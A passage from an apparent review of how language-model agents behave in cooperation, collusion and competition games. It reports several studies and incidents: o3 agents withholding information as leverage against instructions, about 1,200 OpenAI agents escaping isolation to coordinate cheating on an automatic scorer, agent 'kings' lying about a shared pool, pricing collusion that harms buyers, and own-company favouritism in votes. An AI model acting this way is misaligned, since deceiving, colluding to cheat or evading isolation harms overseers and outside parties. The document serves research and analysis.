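| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

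With the usual prompt, every model except Grok paid almost the same amount at all positive risk levels. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk. Those payments benefit nobody, so caution and concern for the group can't explain them. The prompt's wording can at least partly explain them, because it told agents that the group "must" reach the target and never stated the player's goal. Agents may have paid because they read this as an instruction. When the prompt stated the goal, Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying at zero risk, whereas neutral wording alone made little difference.

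Even with the goal stated, Claude and Gemini contributed about as much at a 10% risk of losing everything as at a 90% risk. A very risk-averse player might pay 20 units to avoid even the 10% risk. However, when Huynh and colleagues asked in separate calls which strategy had the higher average payoff, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk. Their contributions barely changed, except that GPT, when the goal was stated, went from a small contribution at low risk to the full share at high risk.

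People did respond to the risk in an earlier experiment with the same rules. They reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

Success rates alone would have given a misleading ranking of the models. Gemini and Grok reached the target in every game, but Gemini's agents kept 20 units each on average and Grok's only 5, because Grok kept contributing after the target was safe. Qwen reached the target in just 2% of games. Its agents typically contributed 2 units each in every round but the tenth, when they contributed nothing, which left the pool short of the target at about 108. Defecting in a known last round is the best reply in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a game with a threshold it can waste everything the group has already contributed.

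One such agent can make an otherwise successful group fail often. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok agents coped better with a Qwen member because they contributed more than they needed to.

Agents adapted more to their partners than to the risk. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five programs that always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4 or copied the group. For every model except Grok, partner type explained 69–92% of the variation in payments across the three fixed-payment types, and risk explained at most 5%. But the models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of these the best reply was the equal share they usually paid anyway. Claude and Gemini mostly stopped paying once the outcome was settled. Qwen and Grok paid an average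 of 8 to 16 more units after that point against partners that always paid nothing or always paid 4. The prompt listed past contributions without adding them up, so poor arithmetic may account for some of this waste.

### Selfish and collective strategies in large groups

Experiments with hundreds of agents require many model calls if a model has to choose every move. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. In half of the prompts they asked for a selfish strategy, using words such as "opportunistic", and in the other half for a collective one, using words such as "altruistic". The models wrote 9,216 programs for three 20-round games: a public goods game, a threshold game and a shared-resource game.

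Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. The users' agents played in random groups, and users tended to copy others who earned more. The table shows the population after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
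|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Larger groups did much worse in all three games, but in the public goods game the return on contributing also fell as groups grew. The multiplier stayed at 2, so a contributed unit returned 0.5 to its giver in a group of four and only 0.03 in a group of 64. On Demuynck and colleagues' index of competitiveness, the game's score rises from 0.75 to 0.98, which is close to zero-sum. Isolating the effect of group size would require an experiment that kept the return at 0.5.

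Small groups also help cooperation because their makeup varies more. Some random groups of four consist entirely of collective agents, and these can earn more than other groups, which gives users a reason to adopt collective agents. Groups of 64 all have roughly the same mix of agents, so users mainly see free-riders out-earning contributors in the same group.

A selection simulation by Huynh and colleagues supports this explanation. When the whole population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen, which contributed the least relative to its partners. At 90% risk, the selected models reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. When 30 agents mixed across groups of six, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Enlarging the population therefore helped, although enlarging the groups hurt, because only a larger population let agents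 compare results across different groups.

The models also interpreted the same attitude differently. In the public goods game, GPT's selfish strategies earned close to the lowest possible total when they played one another, while Gemini's still did fairly well because they often cooperated before the last round. But Gemini's collective strategies were the least cooperative of the three. When 64 agents shared a resource, even groups made up entirely of these strategies achieved only about half of the possible welfare.

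### One agent with more power

In the games so far, all players have had the same options. Borah compared a shared-resource game in which agents have equal power with three versions in which one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. In the first, that agent is a boss, who can take up to $30 like everyone else. In the second, it is a king, who can take everything that remains. In the third, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it. In each game, all four agents were copies of the same model, and each model played each version five times. The table shows the average number of rounds the pool lasted, out of 12.

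| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Across the eleven models that Borah tested, the share of runs lasting the full 12 rounds fell by an average of 35% with a boss, 73% with a king and 87% with a king who could lie. The unlimited right to take caused most of the drop, and the ability to lie added comparatively little.

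A selfish king should leave most of the pool alone until the last round, unless the other players are about to destroy it anyway. Suppose the other three players take $18 each, leaving $66. Taking all of it earns the king 22 points once and empties the pool, while taking nothing earns 16.5 points and lets the pool return to $120 for the next round. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king followed this strategy.

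Most of the other kings did badly even by their own standards, although they could work out the better plan. In a separate test, the six models in the table chose sustainable use over immediate maximum extraction 92–96% of the time. GPT-4o mini correctly identified a sustainable amount to take in every test question, yet as king it took 96% of what the others had left. The collective-risk game showed a similar gap between models' answers and their contributions.

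Borah reports a strong correlation (−0.86) between the share the leader took and how long the pool lasted. This is almost guaranteed, since taking more drains the pool, and it doesn't explain why the leaders took so much. The results are also only roughly comparable with human behavior, because in the human experiment the game is based on, by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, each group played only once, so a king had no future rounds to protect.

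### When helping is free

All these games give at least some players a reason not to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that reason. Its setup resembles the earlier two-button example, where your choice affects only the other player's payoff and harmony is 0.

Ten copies of a model work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, and each agent starts with a different set. Each agent always has two open tasks. A task requires four particular pieces and earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. A public directory lists who holds which pieces. Agents can send as many messages and pieces as they like at no cost, and a sender keeps a copy of any piece it sends. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others.

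The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A program that did this completed 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues compared eight models with it, then automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness to help from inability to do the work. Agents only had to share and submit when requests were automatic, and only had to request and submit when sharing was automatic. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of 204. The last column shows results when agents made all the choices themselves but the sender received $1,000 for each piece shared.

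| Model | Agents do everything | Automatic requests | Automatic sharing | $1,000 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 33% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 7% |

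Gemini 2.5 Flash shared well but struggled to request and submit. GPT-4.1-mini was poor at both. o3 and GPT-5-mini played almost perfectly when the program shared for them, but completed under 20% of the possible tasks when it made only the requests and left the sharing to them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these two models and o3-mini understood the task but withheld information.

The o3 agents' private notes support this conclusion. A keyword search found that 39% of them mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. One note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The search found no such language in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude. Holding out for a trade conflicted with the instruction to maximise everyone's revenue, though it could make sense for an agent that wanted to maximise only its own.

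The evidence that o3-mini withheld help is much weaker. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when its requests were made automatically, which shouldn't happen if an agent is willing and able to share. It answered 77% of requests, down from 95%, and submitted 61% of ready tasks, down from 95%. But failing to submit a ready task isn't withholding, and only 0.1% of its notes contained withholding language. The automatic requests may have disrupted its work in some other way, perhaps by giving it too many messages to handle.

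With the bonus, helping others also benefits the sender. If we value each of a task's four pieces at $2,500 for the recipient, harmony rises from 0 to about 0.69. Any positive bonus should persuade an indifferent agent, and $1,000 is more than a token amount, because senders could together earn up to $4,000 on one $10,000 task. Agents could create a similar incentive without outside money by agreeing to share revenue.

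The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. It raised output by 75% for GPT-5-mini, 47% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20% for o3-mini, and hardly changed it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yadav and colleagues also tried spelling out the best policy without a bonus, which raised output by 83% for o3, 99% for GPT-5-mini and 78% for DeepSeek-R1. o3 gained much more from the bonus than from clearer instructions, but the other two gained less, so vague instructions were probably a large part of their problem. Even for o3, the bonus did more than encourage sharing. The share of requests it answered rose only from 60% to 69%, while the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 45% to 77%.

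Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between general capability and output across eight models, all from 2025. That is too few models to rule out a real correlation.

More recent agents have helped one another without a bonus. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation, found a way to exchange messages during a test of hacking skills. Many had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to cheat the automatic scorer. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others useful information.

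These agents often had little to lose. Recruiters among them looked for agents that had nearly used up their budget. When one agent believed it was disqualified, they pressed it to help by pointing out that doing so would not lower its score. Such agents gave up almost nothing by helping, as did every agent in Yadav and colleagues' experiment. METR doesn't report how often agents refused or whether those with a good chance of passing were less willing, so we can't tell from the incident how much of their own payoff agents would have given up to help.

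## How much weight models give to other players' payoffs

To measure how much an agent values another player's payoff, we need to know how many of its own points it would give up for each point the other player gains. The usual way to express this is to suppose that a player values each outcome at

$$\text{own payoff} + w \times \text{the other player's payoff}$$

A player that gives the other's points a weight of w = 0 is selfish, and one with w = 1 counts them as fully as its own. At w = 0.5, a player would give up 1 point if the other gained more than 2. A negative w describes rivalry, as when GPT-5-mini gave up a point so that its peer would get five fewer.

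The table shows which game the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 effectively becomes when both players have the same w. The four middle columns give each outcome's value to you.

| w | Both cooperate | Only you cooperate | Only you defect | Both defect | Resulting game | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | −0.69 |
| 1/4 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 5 | 1.25 | Border with chicken | −0.33 |
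| 1/2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.5 | Chicken | +0.24 |
| 2/3 | 5 | 3.33 | 5 | 1.67 | Cooperation becomes dominant | +0.64 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | Common-interest game | +1 |

Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting 1 + w, so cooperating is at least as good once w reaches 1/4. Against a cooperator, the values are 3 + 3w and 5, so the threshold is 2/3. A player whose w is between the thresholds does the opposite of what it expects from the other player, as in chicken. From 2/3 upwards, cooperation is the best reply to both actions, though at exactly 2/3 it ties with defection against a cooperator.

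Zizzo calls this change of payoffs a harmony transformation because harmony rises with w, as the last column shows. In any two-player game, a large enough w, which never needs to exceed 1, also makes the outcome with the highest total payoff an equilibrium. Zizzo points out that a player will behave as if it were more altruistic if the wording of a game makes the players' interests look more aligned. A w inferred from behaviour may therefore reflect the description of the game, or a hope of future cooperation, as much as concern for the other player.

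### Inferring the weight from quantities

A single choice in a prisoner's dilemma shows only whether the weight w is above or below a threshold. A Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce, allows a finer estimate. The price falls as total output rises, so each firm's output lowers the price its rivals receive.

Suppose the price is *b* minus total output *X*, and production costs nothing. A firm producing $x_i$ earns $x_i(b - X)$. One more unit brings in the price, but it also reduces the price of the firm's other units and of all its rivals' units. A firm that gives weight w to its rivals' profits should stop expanding when

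$$b - X - x_i - w(X - x_i) = 0$$

If all *n* firms are identical, each produces

$$x = \frac{b}{n + 1 + w(n-1)}$$

This is the Nash quantity, b/(n + 1), at w = 0 and the joint optimum, b/(2n), at w = 1. For two firms and b = 15, the results are:

| w | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 4.29 | 6.43 | 27.6 | 36.7 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 28.1 | 28.1 |

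Buyers' surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. When w rises from 0 to 1, the two firms together gain 6.25 and the buyers lose 21.9 in surplus. Competition law calls this cooperation between sellers "collusion". A model can place a high w on a rival's payoff and still give no weight to anyone outside the game.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used this method to estimate w for agents built on Google's Gemini Pro. In one game, the players are buyers whose purchases raise the price. The algebra is the same, but the buyers' restraint harms the seller. In a second game, players bid for shares of a network's capacity and receive them in proportion to their bids.

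The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximise the current round's payoff and ignore the future played best replies and converged to the Nash equilibrium. Agents asked for the highest total over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on where they started. When the prompt didn't mention the time horizon, play was unstable.

A third kind of prompt produced cooperation, but it came close to giving the agents the answer. The bidding-game version included the fact that everyone gains if all bids fall by the same factor, along with instructions to signal cooperation with a low bid, match a rival that did the same, and punish one that didn't. With two players and capacity worth 2, the Nash bid is 0.5 and leaves each player with 0.5. One agent dropped its bid to 0.1 while the other bid 0.2, reasoning that each would earn 0.9 if both bid 0.1.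 The agents' payoffs eventually settled near the joint optimum. Yao and colleagues describe this as maximising social welfare, but equal bids divide the capacity the same way whether they are high or low, so the players' gain comes entirely from the network operator.

Yao and colleagues don't print the prompt for the quantity game, so it isn't clear how much those agents were told. With b = 15, both agents started at the Nash quantity of 5. In round 2 the first agent cut its quantity to 4, which implies a w of 0.4. The second agent followed, and by round 5 both were at 3.75, which implies a w of 1.

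This w did not last. When the researchers forced one player up to 5.625, its most profitable deviation, the other player immediately raised its quantity to 5, and its estimated w fell to 0. That player returned to 3.75 once the deviator had cut back sharply. Without this interference, w was 0.6 in round 9 and 0 in the last round, when the agent played its exact best reply. With more than two players, cooperation developed if the agents could see each other's quantities, but they behaved erratically if they saw only the total. Cooperation also ended abruptly when the players valued the good very differently.

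Yao and colleagues interpret the pattern as altruism that fades as the game nears its end, and they stress how often the agents reasoned about fairness. A simpler explanation is that the agents were selfish and held back only while doing so could influence their rivals. This also fits the drop to 0 in the last round.

The estimates are also fragile. The formula uses the rival's actual quantity, which an agent can't see when it chooses. In round 2, the first agent dropped to 4 while the second stayed at 5. The formula gives the second agent a w of 0.25 for that round, even though its quantity hadn't changed, but the paper records 0. After the forced deviation, 5 was above the best reply of 4.69, so the formula gives a slightly negative w. Yao and colleagues instead set w to 0 and attribute the extra output to a separate preference for matching the rival, but one observed quantity can't determine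 both w and the weight on matching.

They also propose a rule for how w changes, which multiplies three factors: whether individual actions are visible, the share of rounds remaining, and a penalty that grows with the rival's deviation. In a ten-round game, this rule would limit w to 0.6 in round 5 and 0.2 in round 9, but the measured values were 1 and 0.6. The rule gets the direction of each effect right, but not the size.

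### Markets without instructions to cooperate

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had GPT-4, now several generations old, play a quantity game without coaching it to cooperate. In each of 300 periods, the model chose an output and an investment that lowered its production costs. They showed it its own record, the total output and the price, but not the market's formula or its rivals' identities.

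In nine runs with two GPT-4 firms, average prices ranged from 110% to over 180% of the Nash price. Output was as low as half the Nash level, while investment stayed close to optimal. In the paper's abstract, prices are "up to 200% above" Nash, but in the results they peak at around 200% *of* Nash, which is half that increase.

Deshpande and Jacobson paired GPT-4 with programs to test whether prices were high because it had failed to find the most profitable output. GPT-4 reached the Nash quantities in all three runs against each of two programs, one that always played those quantities and one that gave the best reply to the previous period. These results count against both that explanation and a fixed concern for rivals. In the two-firm example above, a player with w = 1 facing a rival that always produces 5 would produce only 2.5. GPT-4 held back its output against another GPT-4 but not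 against programs that restraint couldn't influence.

In the market with five firms, prices were 12–32% above Nash. The four largest firms produced less than their Nash quantities. The smallest, with 5% of the market, took advantage of their restraint by producing more than its Nash quantity, and earned over twice its Nash profit. If the model had given the same positive w to rivals' profits in every role, the smallest firm should have held back the most, because nearly all the benefit of a higher price goes to the others. When best-reply programs replaced the two largest firms, the remaining GPT-4 firms moved close to their Nash quantities.

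Firms that set prices directly show a similar pattern. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model sell identical products for up to 1,000 rounds, with ten runs per condition. Each seller was prompted to maximise its profits over time and told how much future profits counted, with a discount factor of 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for myopic ones. With two sellers, the Nash price is $1.47, and the price that maximises joint profit is $1.92.

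Two patient sellers settled at $1.80, 22% above the Nash price, and often wrote about avoiding a price war. Two myopic sellers settled at the Nash price. Both pairs used the same model and differed only in the stated horizon, so the higher price came from what the patient sellers expected to gain later. Hiding one seller's past prices from the other reduced the markup to 7%. This resembles the effect of hiding individual quantities in the study by Yao and colleagues, and is consistent with sellers keeping prices high only if they can check that their rival does too.

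A patient seller paired with a myopic one averaged 10% above Nash, about halfway between the results for two patient sellers and two myopic ones. Keppo and colleagues conclude that unequal patience weakens collusion, but the drop from the patient pair's result may be due to one seller's impatience rather than the inequality itself. A comparison with two moderately patient sellers would help separate these explanations. The paper's theory, which uses the same patience threshold as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, predicts a larger drop, to the Nash price, because collusion requires both sellers to be patient enough. In the run that the paper shows in detail, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the myopic one $1.60. The most profitable reply to $1.65 is about $1.55, so most of the myopic seller's markup was a response to its rival's high price.

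Keppo and colleagues don't estimate w, but their demand formula makes it possible. If each of *n* sellers serves a share *s* of all potential customers, including those who buy nothing, the price should be

$$p = 1 + \frac{0.25}{1 - s\,[1 + w(n-1)]}$$

where 1 is the cost per unit and 0.25 reflects how readily customers switch. The next table uses this formula for the markets in which all sellers were patient.

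| Sellers | Average price | Nash price | Markup over Nash | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 0.7 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% | 1.0 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% | 0.5 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% | 0.4 |

The paper reports smaller markups of 36%, 11% and 3% for three, four and five sellers because it compares every market with the two-seller Nash price, even though the Nash price falls as sellers are added. Collusion weakens from three sellers to five, but five sellers still priced well above their own competitive level. Their prices never settled, and the average uses the lowest price in the final round. Three sellers reached the joint optimum of $2.00 exactly, though they may have agreed on it because it is an obvious round number.

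The method fails for GPT-5-mini, which Keppo and colleagues tested as a check. Two patient copies charged $2.31, well above the price that maximises their joint profit. At that price, each would earn only about 7% more than at the Nash price, compared with 47% more for the DeepSeek sellers. Two myopic copies charged $1.05, barely above cost. Taken literally, these prices imply a w above 3 for the patient sellers and about −10 for the myopic ones. Far more likely, GPT-5-mini was pricing badly in both conditions.

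*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by reporting three scores. They measure how a model trades off two goals, such as colluding and competing, how consistent its choices are, and how competently it performs when the task has a single clear goal. If a model can't find the best price when it is the only seller, its prices in a market with rivals are weak evidence of its attitude to them. More recent models generally scored higher on both consistency and competence, which makes their tendencies easier to interpret.

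Optimising for profit can also make collusion more stable. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two sellers shared a set of strategic instructions, which another language model repeatedly rewrote after reading the market records. That model was told to improve profits and not to use the instructions as a secret channel. After three rounds, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to the monopoly level, though total profit had not changed significantly. The new instructions included keeping a stable discount relative to the rival and avoiding identical prices, and they also worked in markets that had not been used to optimise them. A user who only wants higher profits could therefore end up with agents that appear to have a high w.

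### Social value orientation

Psychologists measure w in people with choices that nobody else can influence, so reciprocity and expectations play no part. The standard test of social value orientation has six questions, each with nine ways of dividing points between yourself and another person. In one question, the options run from 100 for you and 50 for the other to 50 for you and 100 for the other. The result is an angle:

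$$\text{angle} = \arctan\frac{\text{average given to other} - 50}{\text{average kept} - 50}$$

Angles below −12° count as competitive, those from −12° to 22° as individualistic, those from 22° to 57° as prosocial, and those above 57° as altruistic. A player who answers all six questions with the same w can get only a few angles. A w between 0 and 0.41 gives about 8°, one between 0.43 and 1 gives 37°, and one between 1 and 2.33 gives 53°. Prosocial players can therefore be on either side of the 2/3 threshold in the prisoner's dilemma, so the label alone isn't enough to tell whether a person would cooperate with a cooperator.

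In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave models real people's test results and examined how this changed their play in a centipede game. Two players take turns to stop or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass, and whoever stops gets three quarters of it. After six passes, the players get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other. Selfish players who reason backwards from the end would stop at the first turn.

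The game suits the purpose because passing requires more concern for the other player in later turns. At the first turn, stopping gives you 30 and the other player 10. If you pass and they stop, you get 20 and they get 60, so passing is better if w, the weight you give their payoff, is above 0.2. The threshold rises to 0.43 at the second turn and 0.69 at the fifth. These thresholds assume you expect the other player to stop at the next turn. A player who thinks the other might pass would pass at a lower w.

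The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning turned off. Without a profile, most models played very predictably and differently from people. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with the equal ending, while GPT-5.4 almost always stopped from the third turn on. The researchers then used 56 profiles from the human participants, each with the person's six answers, their angle and the corresponding label. The prompt told the model to act accordingly. Models with more prosocial profiles generally stopped less often, as people do. When the models' choices were weighted by how common each profile was, their average error relative to human choices fell by 36% in the version with the equal ending and 25% in the other. But in the version that ends with nothing, a player who tossed a coin at every turn still matched people better than six of the eight models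 did.

These results show that models can translate a described preference into suitable moves, but not that they have a preference of their own. When Saponara and colleagues tested the models without a profile, the angle changed with the order of the options and with the wording. GPT-5.4 appeared self-interested when it chose for itself and prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict what a participant would choose. On average, a model's angle also didn't predict how it played the centipede game by default.

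### Separating preferences from errors

A cooperation rate alone can't distinguish a player who cares about others from one who makes mistakes. A common statistical model assumes that players choose better actions more often, but not always. With two actions, the probability of cooperating is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta D}}$$

where *D* is how much more cooperating is worth to the player than defecting, and β is how precisely the player follows that difference. Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a known defector, where D = 4w − 1. A selfish but careless player with w = 0 and β = 1 cooperates 27% of the time. So does a more careful player with w = 0.2 and β = 5. Against a known cooperator, D = 3w − 2, and the careless player still cooperates 12% of the time, but the careful one only 0.1%. Varying the payoffs and the partner's behaviour therefore makes it possible to estimate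 both numbers.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this on a larger scale in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. (Abels and Lenaerts also worked on the centipede study.) They had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a shared-resource game, each in 500 variants lasting one to five rounds. The prompt told the model what rule its partner, a program, would follow, so the estimate of w doesn't depend on what the model expected its partner to do, as it does in the quantity game.

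Their model of preferences includes the other player's payoff, the gap between the two payoffs, and an environmental outcome that earned nobody any points. They estimated it together with a model of errors that allows for imprecise choices, random lapses, repeating the last action, and neglecting later rounds. Separately, they gave the language models fifteen questionnaire-style tests, including a version of the social value orientation test, and estimated preferences from the answers in the same way.

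Without any instructions about what to value, all three models gave the other person's points about as much weight as their own in the questionnaires (a w of about 1), but w was close to 0 in all three games. The models also gave less weight to the environment in the games than in the questionnaires. Poor planning can't fully explain the gap, because in the last round of every game, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models still earned more for themselves than their questionnaire answers predicted.

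It is still unclear why models' questionnaire answers differ from their play. Models may recognise the questionnaires, many of which are well known, and give the answers that people approve of. Or a game with rounds and a partner may lead them to treat maximising their own score as the goal. In either case, a questionnaire is a poor guide to how these models will play.

Instructions had a much larger effect than any of these differences. Abels and colleagues wrote 23 descriptions of what an agent should value, each with numerical targets. In the games, agents told to be completely selfish gave the other player an average of 5% of their concern for points, while agents told to be completely altruistic gave 93%. Agents followed finer distinctions less reliably. Those told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the shared-resource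 game.

A model of an agent's preferences and errors fitted to one game also usually predicted the agent's choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the agent followed its instructions perfectly. This suggests that the estimates capture something stable about how an agent plays. But Abels and colleagues caution that more than one combination of preferences and errors might explain the same choices. They also used only one wording for each game. If wording can change how harmonious a game appears, as Zizzo argued, a different description of the same payoffs might produce a different w.

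## Rewards for rank: when one agent's gain is another's loss

A leaderboard or tournament rewards an agent for scoring more than the others, however high or low the scores are. With two players, the simplest such reward is your points minus the other player's. If you have 5 points and they have 3, you get 2 and they get −2. The two rewards always add up to zero, so this rule makes any two-player game zero-sum. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) calls the result the relative payoff game. This rule gives the other player's payoff a weight of w = −1, which removes the common-interest part of the original game and doubles the zero-sum part.

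A stag hunt shows what gets lost. The first number in each cell is your payoff.

| | Points: other hunts stag | Points: other hunts hare | Difference: other hunts stag | Difference: other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | −3, 3 |
| **You hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

If each hunter is rewarded for its own points, hunting stag together is an equilibrium, because switching to hare would lower a hunter's reward from 4 to 3. If the reward is instead the hunter's points minus the other hunter's, the same switch raises it from 0 to 3. Hare is also better against a hare hunter (0 instead of −3), so it is dominant. Both hunters end up with 2 points instead of 4, and neither is ahead.

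Even partial rivalry can undermine cooperation in a stag hunt. If your reward is your own points minus a fraction *r* of the other player's, hunting stag together is worth 4 − 4*r* and switching to hare is worth 3, so mutual stag hunting stops being an equilibrium once *r* exceeds 1/4.

Duersch and colleagues give an example in which maximising your lead over an opponent greatly lowers your own score. In their version of chicken, two drivers who swerve get 3 points each, two who drive straight get 0, and one who drives straight against a swerver gets 4 to the other's 1. Your opponent starts by swerving and afterwards copies you whenever you did better in the last round. You maximise your lead by driving straight in every round. This puts you 3 points ahead in the first round, but the opponent then drives straight too, and you both crash in every later round. After ten rounds you have won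 by 4 points to 1, whereas you would both have 30 if you had swerved throughout.

Rewarding rank can hurt the players but benefit outsiders. In the two-firm market described earlier, where the price is 15 minus total output, firms that maximise their own profit produce 5 units each and sell at a price of 5. If each firm instead maximises its profit minus its rival's, they produce 7.5 units each and the price drops to 0. Neither firm earns a profit, but buyers' surplus rises from 50 to 112.5.

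Treating a game as zero-sum does not always lower a player's score. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) gives four examples. In one game, the strategy with the best worst case guarantees a player 5.5 points, while the Nash strategy can yield as little as 2.5.

### Alliances against a third player

With three or more players, each player's reward can be their own points minus the average of the others', and the rewards still add up to zero. But two players can both gain if a third loses, so a contest for rank gives them a reason to cooperate with each other.

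*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game called Matching. Three players each choose 0 or 1 and divide a fixed prize. If all three choose the same number, each gets a third. Otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get half each. Suppose the third player always chooses 0. If you and the second player both choose 1, you each get half, but if you choose 1 alone, you get nothing. The two of you face something close to a stag hunt, in which excluding the third player requires each of you to trust the other to choose 1.

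A second game, Odd One Out, gives the whole prize to the player whose choice differs from the others'. Against the same stubborn opponent, you and your ally could take turns choosing 1 and each average half the prize. But each of you is tempted to choose 1 every time, and if you both do, the opponent wins.

Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games at random. In 54% of them, one player could put the other two in a social dilemma by sticking to a fixed strategy, under a broader definition of social dilemma that includes stag hunts. Simple programs that learned by trial and error handled these situations badly. In Matching, they usually ended up sharing the prize with the player whose strategy was fixed, and in Odd One Out, they tended to end up with nothing.

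*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) studies a more complex version of this problem in a contest modelled on the television show *Survivor*. It reports 999 games, each with seven players drawn from 49 language models. In each of five rounds, the players talk privately in pairs, make a public pitch and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two, and only the winner gets a reward. A player therefore has to outlast its rivals without alienating the ones who will later judge it. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with 14% expected by chance.

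When the two finalists came from different companies, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for the one from their own company. The preference was strongest among OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points, but Murphy found no clear preference among Anthropic's. The players had anonymised names, so the voters were presumably responding to how the finalists wrote or played. The voters had already lost, so favouring a finalist couldn't hurt their own results. Murphy didn't run a version without the winner-take-all reward, so we can't tell from these games how much of the players' behaviour the reward caused.

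### The Hunger Game Debate

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary debate with one framed as a competition. In both, four leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) worked on the same task over several rounds and read one another's proposals. The competitive prompt described the discussion as a zero-sum game with a single winner, whose proposal an evaluator would adopt, and a loser, who would get nothing and "be removed from the platform". It also instructed the models to put completing the task first.

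Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 4 on four behaviours: puffery (exaggerating the value of one's own proposal), incendiary tone, aggressiveness towards the other debaters, and sycophancy. The over-competition score is the average of these four ratings. For the two open-ended tasks, Ma and colleagues also rated how well web search results supported the claims in an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

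| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Survival prompt | Survival prompt and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| | Accuracy | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Research proposals | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
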